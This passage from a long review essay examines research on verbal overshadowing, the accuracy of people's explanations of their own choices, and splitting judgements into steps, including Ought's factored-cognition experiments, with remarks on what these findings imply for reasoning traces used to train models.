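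According to the rival theory, known as business as usual, people solve insight problems with the same conscious steps they use for other problems. They try something, see that it has failed, and deliberately look for another approach, perhaps by checking each word of a riddle for a second meaning. People can report these steps, so thinking aloud should harm performance on insight problems no more than on other problems.

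### Attempts to repeat the result

Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg, who favour the business-as-usual view, tested the effect in 2004 with the candle problem. People receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Fleck and Weisberg gave more training in thinking aloud than Schooler and colleagues had, and found no difference between the 34 people who thought aloud and the 18 who stayed silent.

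With groups of that size, they could easily have missed an effect. If about half of each group solved the problem, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 29 percentage points either way. But Weisberg later found no effect on three insight problems with 55 people in each group, and he and Fleck again found none in a 2013 study with a wider set of problems.

Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, offered a reason why the results might differ. At least two of the three insight problems in Schooler and colleagues' think-aloud experiments were largely spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three of them. The stepwise problems were mostly verbal. Talking might have hurt performance because people had to turn pictures into words, whether or not the problem required insight.

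To separate these possibilities, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of verbal insight, spatial insight, verbal stepwise and spatial stepwise. Half of the students thought aloud, and everyone had up to four minutes per problem. On spatial problems, thinking aloud lowered success from 49% to 42% for insight problems and from 41% to 35% for stepwise ones. On verbal problems, success barely changed for insight problems (65% in silence and 64% aloud) and rose from 54% to 61% for stepwise ones. The effect of thinking aloud differed significantly between spatial and verbal problems, but not between insight and stepwise problems.

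The pattern also appears in the individual problems. By the published success rates, talkers did worse on 12 of the 16 spatial problems (the researchers counted 14) and on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Success on Raven's matrices, which were among the spatial problems, fell from 54% to 41%, although Russo and colleagues had found no significant change on that test.

Gilhooly and colleagues concluded that their results favoured business as usual. *Getting Insight by Talking to Others* (Kiyokawa and Dienes, 2019) disagreed. It used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict a result, to check whether the non-significant difference was evidence against an effect on insight. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 supports the presence of an effect, one below 1/3 supports its absence, and one in between gives little evidence either way.

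They first worked out how large an effect to expect. In Schooler and colleagues' third experiment, talking had cost about 25 points on insight problems and 5 on stepwise ones, a difference of 20. Gilhooly and colleagues had allowed four minutes instead of six, so the expected difference was

20 × 4/6 ≈ 13 points.

The observed difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Kiyokawa and Dienes obtained a Bayes factor of 0.92, which supports neither an effect nor its absence. The settings stated in their paper give about 1.4, which is also inconclusive. In a later review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving* (2020), they reanalysed other experiments in the same way and found that some researchers had been wrong to conclude that there was no overshadowing.

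Their criticism weakens the case against an effect on insight, but it does not establish that the effect exists. Kiyokawa and Dienes's own experiment used a puzzle in which people arrange four pieces into a T. After working on it for five minutes, some people wrote about their attempts and others wrote about their hobbies. Of those who wrote about the puzzle, 8 out of 23 later solved it, compared with 8 out of 11 of the others. Some of the 23 had addressed their notes to themselves and some had written advice for another person, but these groups were much too small to show whether that made a difference.

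### Time limits and picture puzzles

Another possibility is that talking delays insight without preventing it. In *When distraction helps*, Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) gave people seven and a half minutes for each of three picture puzzles. Halfway through, those who thought aloud were well behind those who worked silently, but by the end they had solved 56% of the puzzles, compared with 53% for the silent group. Ball and colleagues suggest that some studies may have failed to replicate the harm from talking because generous time limits let people who talked catch up.

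They seem to have looked at the halfway point because of how the results turned out, which makes the finding less certain. Time limits also don't explain the other studies' results well. Gilhooly and colleagues allowed only four minutes and found no special harm to insight, while a later experiment with a ten-minute limit found a great deal of it.

Ball and colleagues also tested two other groups, whose results are harder to explain under business as usual. One group repeatedly counted aloud from 1 to 7 while working on the puzzles, and the other heard a recorded voice doing the same. Both solved more puzzles than the people who worked without distraction. According to the special-process theory, the numbers interrupted the inner speech that normally gets in the way of insight. If people solved the puzzles by conscious planning, we would expect such distractions to make them do worse.

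The experiment with the ten-minute limit, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025), found the largest effects. In its insight problem, five lines form a deer, and people have to make it face another way by moving one line. In silence, 57% solved it, compared with 13% while talking. Talking had the opposite effect on the stepwise problem, a sum with letters in place of digits, which 30% solved in silence and 80% while talking. Each figure comes from 30 students.

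Macchi and colleagues favour a third theory, in which the hidden work behind insight is purposeful analysis and not just a spread of associations. This analysis would take mental effort, which forced talking would use up. Counting from 1 to 7 takes very little effort, which would explain why it did no harm in Ball and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute. It compares one picture puzzle with one arithmetic puzzle, so it can't separate the effect of insight from the effect of turning pictures into words. Gilhooly and colleagues had identified this problem 15 years earlier. The students also had to explain the procedure they were using, not just think aloud. That may be why talking helped so much with the arithmetic puzzle, even though Fox, Ericsson and Best found an average effect close to zero for plain thinking aloud.

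These experiments are stronger evidence against talking through spatial problems than against talking through insight problems. The largest drops in performance come from studies that relied partly or entirely on picture puzzles. When Gilhooly and colleagues used a broad set of verbal insight problems, talking made hardly any difference on average. But the early experiments on writing down strategies also included verbal problems, and nobody has yet run a study like the robber study on insight problems.

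### Giving reasons for liking a jam

Some choices depend on feelings that people struggle to explain. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam, and some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The researchers compared the students' ratings with those of trained tasters from the American product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who gave reasons agreed little with the experts, while the others agreed with them quite well.

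The students' written reasons corresponded closely to the ratings they later gave, so the students seem to have used those reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who have to justify a preference look for qualities they can name, such as texture, and then base their opinion on those.

It is less obvious that giving reasons made the students' judgement worse. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike may just have different tastes, whereas a witness who picks the wrong man has made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself and that the new attitude might be better informed. But they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, and that analysing their reasons can lead them away from those preferences.

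Forty-nine students is also a small sample for such a well-known result. In a second study, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses, and again concluded that introspection can lead people to make worse decisions. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) also used course choice in *Thinking too much or too little?* to examine how the effect works. They changed the procedure and did not use jam, so we can't tell from their study how reliably the original tasting result would repeat.

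### Three explanations

Verbal overshadowing might have different causes in different tasks. Chin and Schooler (2008) compare three explanations in *Why do words hurt?*, and most of the evidence for them comes from memory experiments.

According to the content explanation, the harm comes from the words people use. Someone who describes a robber's nose as large, when it was only slightly broad, may later look for a man with a large nose. In support of this, Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the greatest harm when people had to fill 25 lines with description, even if they felt they were guessing. A wine experiment also fits this explanation. Describing a wine made it harder for untrained regular drinkers to recognise it later, but not for trained tasters or people who didn't drink wine. Presumably the regular drinkers could taste more than they had words for.

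But many studies have found no relationship between how well people describe a face and how well they recognise it, which suggests that bad descriptions don't do all the damage. Describing one face can also impair memory for another face that the person never described. In one experiment, people saw a car and a face, and describing the car made them worse at recognising both.

The processing explanation is that describing something temporarily changes how people think. We tend to recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and someone who has just listed features may look at the line-up in the same way. Macrae and Lewis found a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones. Those who had to name the small letters were worse at picking out the robber afterwards, and those who named the large letters were better. A temporary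 shift would also explain why a 20-minute crossword between description and line-up removed most of the harm in the replication.

This explanation extends more easily to reasoning, since people might also get stuck on the details of an insight problem. It also suggests that talking could affect some people more than others. In a 2002 study by Kim, thinking aloud made East Asian Americans perform worse on reasoning problems but not European Americans, although all were native English speakers. Chin and Schooler connect this to evidence that East Asians rely more on holistic thinking, but they admit that researchers had rarely tried to measure the supposed shift directly.

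The criterion explanation holds that describing a face leaves people's memory of it intact but makes them more cautious about choosing anyone. When Clare and Lewandowsky left the culprit out of a line-up, people who had written a description did better because they more often refused to pick an innocent person. The effect of describing the face disappeared when everyone had to choose someone. The errors in Alogna and colleagues' replication also fit this explanation. Among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say he was not there, while the others were more likely to pick the wrong man.

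Greater caution cannot fully explain overshadowing, since other experiments have found it even when people had to choose a face. Caution also has no obvious role in a coin puzzle. But it may account for some of the 16-point drop in the replication, where the robber was always in the line-up, so declining to choose a face always counted as a failure. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to matter in different situations, and *When do words hurt?* also argues for several processes.

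### Which tasks are at risk

The evidence that putting thoughts into words hurts performance is strongest for face recognition, provided that people describe the face shortly before the test. It is unclear, though, how much of the loss comes from damage to memory and how much from caution. The evidence for spatial problems is moderately good, because Gilhooly and colleagues found small losses across many problems, and having to translate images into words is a plausible cause. Researchers still dispute whether the effect occurs with verbal insight problems. For matters of taste, the main evidence is still a few studies by the researchers who proposed the effect.

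Putting thoughts into words can also make people worse at recognizing analogies, which may matter more for written reasoning than its effects on remembering faces or judging jam. In *Skimming the surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004), people read several stories and later read a new one that shared its underlying structure with one earlier story and only surface details with another. People who thought aloud were more likely to recall the story with the same surface details and less likely to recall the true analogy. In a 1999 experiment by Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, people who listed reasons for their judgements were also worse at telling sound analogies from superficial ones.

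People routinely reason by analogy in science, law and politics, so a tendency to settle for surface matches could affect many kinds of reasoning trace. But Schooler took part in both studies, and he later listed analogical reasoning among the areas where his early results had become harder to reproduce.

In 1993, Schooler and colleagues suspected that putting thoughts into words would also impair creative work, practised physical skills and the unconscious learning of patterns. Researchers have since tried some of these tasks on language models. Schooler and colleagues had no theory that could identify such tasks in advance, so they advised anyone who collects think-aloud records to include a silent group for comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues did so for the Game of 24, but its players work with numbers they can simply say aloud, so verbal overshadowing would be least expected there.

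## Do the reasons people give match what moved them?

A silent comparison group can show whether talking changes how well people do a task, but not whether what they say about their thinking is true. To check that, researchers need an independent way of knowing what influenced people. They often change one detail of the situation for only some people. If the change affects people's choices, the researchers know of at least one influence and can see whether anyone mentions it.

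### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several small ones of their own. In the most famous, 52 passers-by in what they thought was a consumer survey looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

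Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They planned their word-association experiment more carefully. 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at a later answer. For example, learning "ocean–moon" might make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight hints doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

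Some of those explanations may have been correct. If the hint raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and for some of them the real reason could be that their mother used that detergent. The experiment shows that the students' reasons left out something important, but not which students' reasons were wrong.

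When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number the pairs had influenced. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, while for others, more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs had probably affected.

### Plausible theories

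Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the cause of a choice judge which causes are plausible, rather than remembering how they made it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies hadn't come. He is often right, but an outsider with the same beliefs about why people enjoy parties would be right just as often.

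If this account is right, people should also blame plausible causes that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a film while somebody ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's accounts of what had influenced their judgements with outsiders' predictions. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details between files, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then reported how each detail had affected each judgement. Other women, who had not read a file, predicted the effects from a one-line description of each detail.

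| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and the actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials should count, and the outsiders were just as accurate there (.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows just the general situation.

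The test is good, but this experiment applied it weakly. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a value of .11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.86 to .90. The averages also hide differences between people. If spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, the average effect would be close to zero even if all the readers knew exactly how it had affected them. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

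### Causes and considerations

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than participants' reports. They also allowed that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued further that the results could reflect people's guesses about what the experimenter expected, that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that the comparison with outsiders was confounded.

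Philosophers have questioned what the shoppers were being asked. "Why did you choose that pair?" can be a request for the consideration the shopper acted on, or for whatever caused her to see things that way. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, illustrates the difference with Professor Moody, whose moods affect his marking. In a bad mood, he finds an essay's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian and marks the essay down. In another mood, he might have found the reference imaginative. His mood explains why he found it pedestrian, but his reason for the low mark is still that it was pedestrian. Similarly, a shopper who says she chose her pair because it was smoother may be giving her actual reason, even if the pair was no smoother than the others.

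*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) separates the psychological causes of a decision from the process of deciding. It argues that introspection is properly about the process, and that sceptics have treated ignorance of the causes as ignorance of the process. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with other ways of answering, such as reasoning or looking back. A shopper who has already chosen must remember or work out how she did it, so her mistakes may be weak evidence of what she could have noticed while choosing.

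These objections limit what the stocking study can prove. A shopper may not know what made a pair seem smoother and still know that she chose it for its smoothness. But the study doesn't show that the shoppers really chose for the reasons they gave. A shopper may have noticed the smoothness before she chose, or thought of it only when the interviewer asked.

A trace of the considerations people acted on could be useful even if it left out the causes behind them. But if the shoppers thought of smoothness only after choosing, a model trained on their records would learn to present an afterthought as a step in the decision.

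### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme had continued its work. Hall and Johansson's group had recently introduced a method that could detect when an individual gave reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

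*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card from behind the chosen one across the table, covering the photograph itself with a sleeve. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen it. Each person made 15 choices and explained six of them, three of which followed a swap.

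People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) straight away. The detection rate was still no more than 26% after including people who said afterwards that something had been wrong and could point to a swapped face. People did better when they had unlimited time to choose, but were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

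Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. People may also judge what they chose partly by what their hands did. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting the face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement.

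Some of the explanations in the 2005 experiment were clearly confabulations. They referred to features that only the substitute face had, as when someone who picked a blonde woman says he liked her dark hair. Sandis's distinction doesn't help here, because dark hair can't have been a consideration in favour of choosing the blonde woman. A few clearly described the original choice instead, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman says he liked her smile. Others, such as that she had a nice face, could have been about either photograph.

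The researchers then compared these explanations with those people gave for their real choices. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence, and the two sets were about equally long. People questioned their own motives a little more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of the explanations.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulations too. Similar wording is weak evidence for that, since explanations from different sources can sound alike. A person might explain her actual choice by remembering that she liked the woman's eyes, and explain a swapped photograph by looking for something to like in it. The similarity does mean that researchers would struggle to remove confabulated reasons from a dataset by discarding those that sound vague or unsure.

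### Recalling the choice first

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but handled one of the three swaps differently. After the participant chose, the experimenter handed back the photograph face down and, before she turned it over, interviewed her about the choice. The interview was meant to make her relive the moment, not justify her choice. The experimenter asked what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling as she began to choose, and brought her back to that moment whenever she drifted into explanations or general beliefs.

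After these interviews, people noticed 80% of the swaps. On trials without an interview, their results resembled those of the original experiment, in which people noticed about 20%, a figure adjusted for the extra suspicion that follows a first detection. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with expert guidance.

The interview may not be the only reason people noticed more swaps. In the interview trials, people could recall their choice before they saw the wrong face, while in the others they were already looking at the wrong face when the experimenter asked for reasons. A third kind of trial, in which people just waited with the photograph face down, would show how much the questioning added. Noticing a swap also shows only that someone remembers which face she chose, and she could still be wrong about why she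 liked it.

Even so, the experiment suggests that anyone collecting reasons should ask for them before showing people the outcome. Annotators who see a finished answer and then have to explain it are in much the same position as the person holding the wrong photograph.

### Choosing between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that people can know how they choose. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Another group chose between real films, and later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

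In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight and calculates the value of an option as

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉.

Each *a* is the option's score on an attribute, and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen might score 0.9 on size and 0.1 on the kitchen, for a value of about 0.70. A smaller home with a good kitchen might score 0.4 on size and 0.9 on the kitchen, for a value of 0.48, so this person should prefer the large one.

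People often simplify the calculation. They may look at a single attribute, give equal weight to all the attributes they care about, or note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Morris and colleagues searched for the weights and the combination of shortcuts that best explained each person's 100 choices, and compared these with what the person reported on rating scales.

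| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row excludes people who used only one attribute, because they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. They were about half of the people choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films. The correlations fall only slightly without them, so most of the accuracy doesn't come from these people.

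People knew less about their method than about their weights. They identified the right combination of shortcuts two to three times as often as the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, but at least half still got some part of it wrong. This might happen because someone can know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she considered how much larger one home was or just picked the larger one.

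The researchers also applied a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed new participants every choice one person had made, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The people who had made the choices still did better. For the weights, their average correlation was .17 higher than the observers' for homes and .25 higher for films. Their advantage on the method was smaller but significant.

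This advantage might not come from introspection. Someone who has always hated small flats could infer how much size matters to her from what she already knows about herself. Morris and colleagues think this can't explain the whole difference, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate. Wherever the advantage came from, participants knew something that a well-informed and motivated observer could not work out.

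Many experts would not have expected this result. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted a higher value.

However, the task made accurate reporting easier, because a table displayed every attribute, people used the same attributes 100 times, and the rating scales listed them again. Participants also described their method in their own words, which is closer to a written trace, but the researchers did not analyse those descriptions. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

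These results don't contradict the stocking study, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes people had been looking at, while the shoppers had no reason to suspect that position mattered. The same person could accurately report how much size and traffic mattered to her and still not notice that she favoured the home on the right. Morris and colleagues suggest testing something similar by using subtle visual cues known to shift such choices and asking people how their choices changed.

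### Forgotten and invented steps

A preference that someone applies 100 times is easier to report afterwards than the steps they took on a single problem. Russo and colleagues had some people solve problems in silence and then report what they had been thinking. Half of them saw only their answer while they reported, and the other half saw the original problem. Russo and colleagues compared these reports with those of people who had thought aloud.

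People who saw only their answer made 4.6 statements for each of Raven's matrices, compared with 17.7 for people who thought aloud. They left out about 80% of the early steps but only about 30% of the final ones. A record made this way would mostly show the end of a calculation.

People who could see the problem reported more, and Russo and colleagues suspected that they were making some of it up. The clearest sign came from addition, where they made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for people who thought aloud. (The article calls this difference a decrease, but its averages show an increase.) Anyone who can add can look at the numbers and describe the steps without remembering taking them.

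This is indirect evidence of fabrication, since nobody could observe the original thoughts. People who add numbers while talking may not have time to mention every step, and some of the extra statements might be steps they took. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no perfectly valid record to compare the reports with. The forgetting is harder to explain away, because it appeared in all four tasks.

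### Answers that come before their reasons

Thinking aloud avoids most of the forgetting, but the reasoning a person voices may not have produced the answer. Psychologists have studied this with reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people think of first place, but the correct answer is second. Researchers usually assume that people who answer correctly have resisted the tempting answer by reasoning.

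In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), 47 people thought aloud while answering ten verbal questions like this one. For 19.8% of the correct answers, they simply gave an answer, such as "2nd", without reconsidering their first response or giving a reason for any response. But 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers involved some reflection, as when someone hesitated over first place but still chose it.

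The mathematical version of the test seems to produce far more answers of this kind. Byrd and colleagues cite a 2017 think-aloud study by Szaszi and colleagues in which 77% of the correct responses began with the correct answer. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Bago and De Neys, who had people answer once under time pressure or while distracted, and again after time to think. Of those who were right the second time, 67% had been right the first time.

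People can get the right answer immediately without any hidden reasoning. In about a quarter of Byrd and colleagues' recordings, participants mentioned having seen at least one of the questions before, and these people did much better on the test. Others may have practised similar problems until the steps became automatic. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, they would then have nothing to report.

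Reasoning that follows an answer may be a check on it rather than a confabulation. Someone who answers "second place" to a question about a race may then picture the runners, and would change her answer if the picture didn't fit. A think-aloud record preserves this order, but a worked solution usually puts the reasoning first. A model trained on worked solutions would learn to present reasoning that checked an answer as if it had produced the answer.

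### Timing, content and task

Think-aloud records are the most trustworthy source for the steps of a single problem, because people forget those steps quickly. Asking people promptly helps much less when the question is what caused their choice. The shoppers explained their choice as soon as they announced it, and the people in the photograph experiment explained theirs within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson thought that further delay would make explanations less accurate, because people would forget the real influences and give more stereotyped answers. But Morris and colleagues' participants could still report their weights after 100 choices, probably because each choice reminded them of what they cared about.

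The accuracy of a report depends at least as much on its subject as on when someone makes it. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and intending, and that they can describe intermediate results on the way to an answer. One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor who solved the problem recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have pictured them, so his report could accurately describe a step in his thinking but leave out what prompted it.

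According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report the influences on their judgements best when their training or culture tells them what should count. A mechanic, for example, can say fairly accurately which signs point to an ignition fault. People have no such guide when they form first impressions or choose between near-identical goods, and the real influence may sound too silly to mention. But familiar rules also make a report easier to invent. A mechanic who recognised the fault at once could list the standard checks afterwards, and the list would look just like the record of someone who had worked through them.

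## What changes when a judgement is split into separate recorded steps?

The main attraction of splitting a judgement into separate steps is that it can make the conclusion depend on the recorded steps. For example, a mechanic might recognise a fault first and fill in the checks afterwards. To prevent this, a garage could give each check to a different mechanic, none of whom knew what the others had found, and diagnose the car from their reports alone. The worry is that an experienced mechanic recognises the fault from a mixture of noise, smell and engine hesitation that none of the separate checks would pick up.

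Someone who thinks aloud at least reasons in her own way. In decomposition, a procedure sets where each step ends, and she might not have divided the question that way herself.

### Factored cognition

The nonprofit research organisation Ought studied an extreme version of this idea, which it called factored cognition. Ought (2018) asked whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the larger question. Ideally, every piece is self-contained, so a participant working on part of a hard physics problem should be able to do her part without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics.

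Ought ran its experiments with people but meant to replace them with models over time. Many samples of ten minutes of a person's work are much easier to collect than many samples of ten years of it. A model could learn from the short samples both how to split a question and how to answer the smaller ones. If hard questions can still be answered correctly after being split this way, many copies of the model working together might handle questions that no single copy could, and developers could train the next model to imitate the whole group.

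Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an early trial in which GPT-2 was trained on human examples of splitting a numerical question into parts. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in a tiny species of frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's splits matched the human ones 15% of the time. This result is weak evidence about current models, but the experiments with people have stayed more relevant.

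### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles that require a computer program. It ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with the puzzle and the previous players' notes and code before handing over to someone new.

The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and the organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The relay was probably less efficient, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody ran a proper comparison with solo players and only 25 of the puzzles had more than five turns.

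The longest chain had 41 players and failed. One line of the program set the first digit of a number wrongly, and nobody found the mistake in ten minutes. A participant later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding a bug often meant understanding both the puzzle and the code.

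These players could, in principle, read everything. They lost the context because they had no time to take it in.

### Judging one step of an argument

In 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the first version, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of answers went to another judge, who could ask further questions. One tree of questions ran for over two months, with 22 participants and 195 assignments, and never reached a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to work reliably.

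*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Ought (2020), reports a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each with supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges never saw the review. Each saw a single step and estimated the probability that the claim in it was true, given the smaller claims or quotations beneath it. At least four people judged every step, and the procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

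| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are flattering because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining several people's judgements separately for each row, after seeing the data, to let few false claims through. With the median judgement and a pass mark of 75%, only 55% of the verdicts on the longer arguments were correct, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought called the method brittle and could not show that the longer arguments did better than the short ones.

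The procedure rejected most of the true claims even at its best settings, and some of that follows from arithmetic. The longer arguments had about four steps each. If judges pass a sound step 80% of the time, and their errors on different steps are independent, a sound four-step argument gets through with a probability of only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The other errors show what went missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotations, in which Ebert called them "kids" and "brats". He meant that they were immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell, since one of them had finished college. But the clues were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters in which to rebut the claim.

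Splitting the judgement caused similar problems for true claims. One reviewer described a decent woman's bad week in detail: an old racist at work, a truck spewing smoke, a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, but no single sentence does. Of the 12 true claims that the procedure rejected at a middling setting, Ought found that 6 relied on indirect evidence like this. Careless choices by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections, so splitting the judgement was not the only cause.

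The experiment had no group of judges who saw the same argument all at once. Without them, we can't tell how much accuracy the judges lost because the argument was split and how much they would have lost anyway by not reading the review. Ought hoped to test deeper arguments and longer texts, but a reader commenting on its forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* looked for later results of this kind and could not find any.

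### Estimating a quantity in parts

Researchers on forecasting had studied splitting long before, mostly with numbers, where it is easy to see what happens to errors. Suppose someone wants to know how much the residents of a city spend on haircuts each year. Say that there are a million of them, with six haircuts a year at £20 each, so that the true figure is

1,000,000 × 6 × £20 = £120 million.

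A person with no feel for such sums might guess £20 million, which is too low by a factor of six. If she estimates the parts instead, she may put the population 25% too high and the number of haircuts 20% too low:

1,250,000 × 4.8 × £20 = £120 million.

Her errors cancel. But if she guesses 25% too high on all three parts, she gets

1,250,000 × 7.5 × £25 ≈ £234 million,

which is almost double the true figure, because 1.25³ ≈ 1.95.

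If her errors on the three parts are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.25, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 1.25^√3 ≈ 1.47. Splitting then helps her only if her direct guess would usually be off by more than that. An accountant who can guess a salon chain's total to within 30% should guess it directly. Adding estimates is safer than multiplying them, because if the spending estimate for every district were 25% too high, the total would be only 25% too high. According to the review chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

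In one of the first experiments, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, 1975) gave 151 people either a whole problem or a split version. Splitting improved accuracy, most of all where people knew little. MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) later collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people to test whether splitting helped only with large, unfamiliar quantities. The table shows the factor by which the average estimate missed the true value, so 1 would be perfect.

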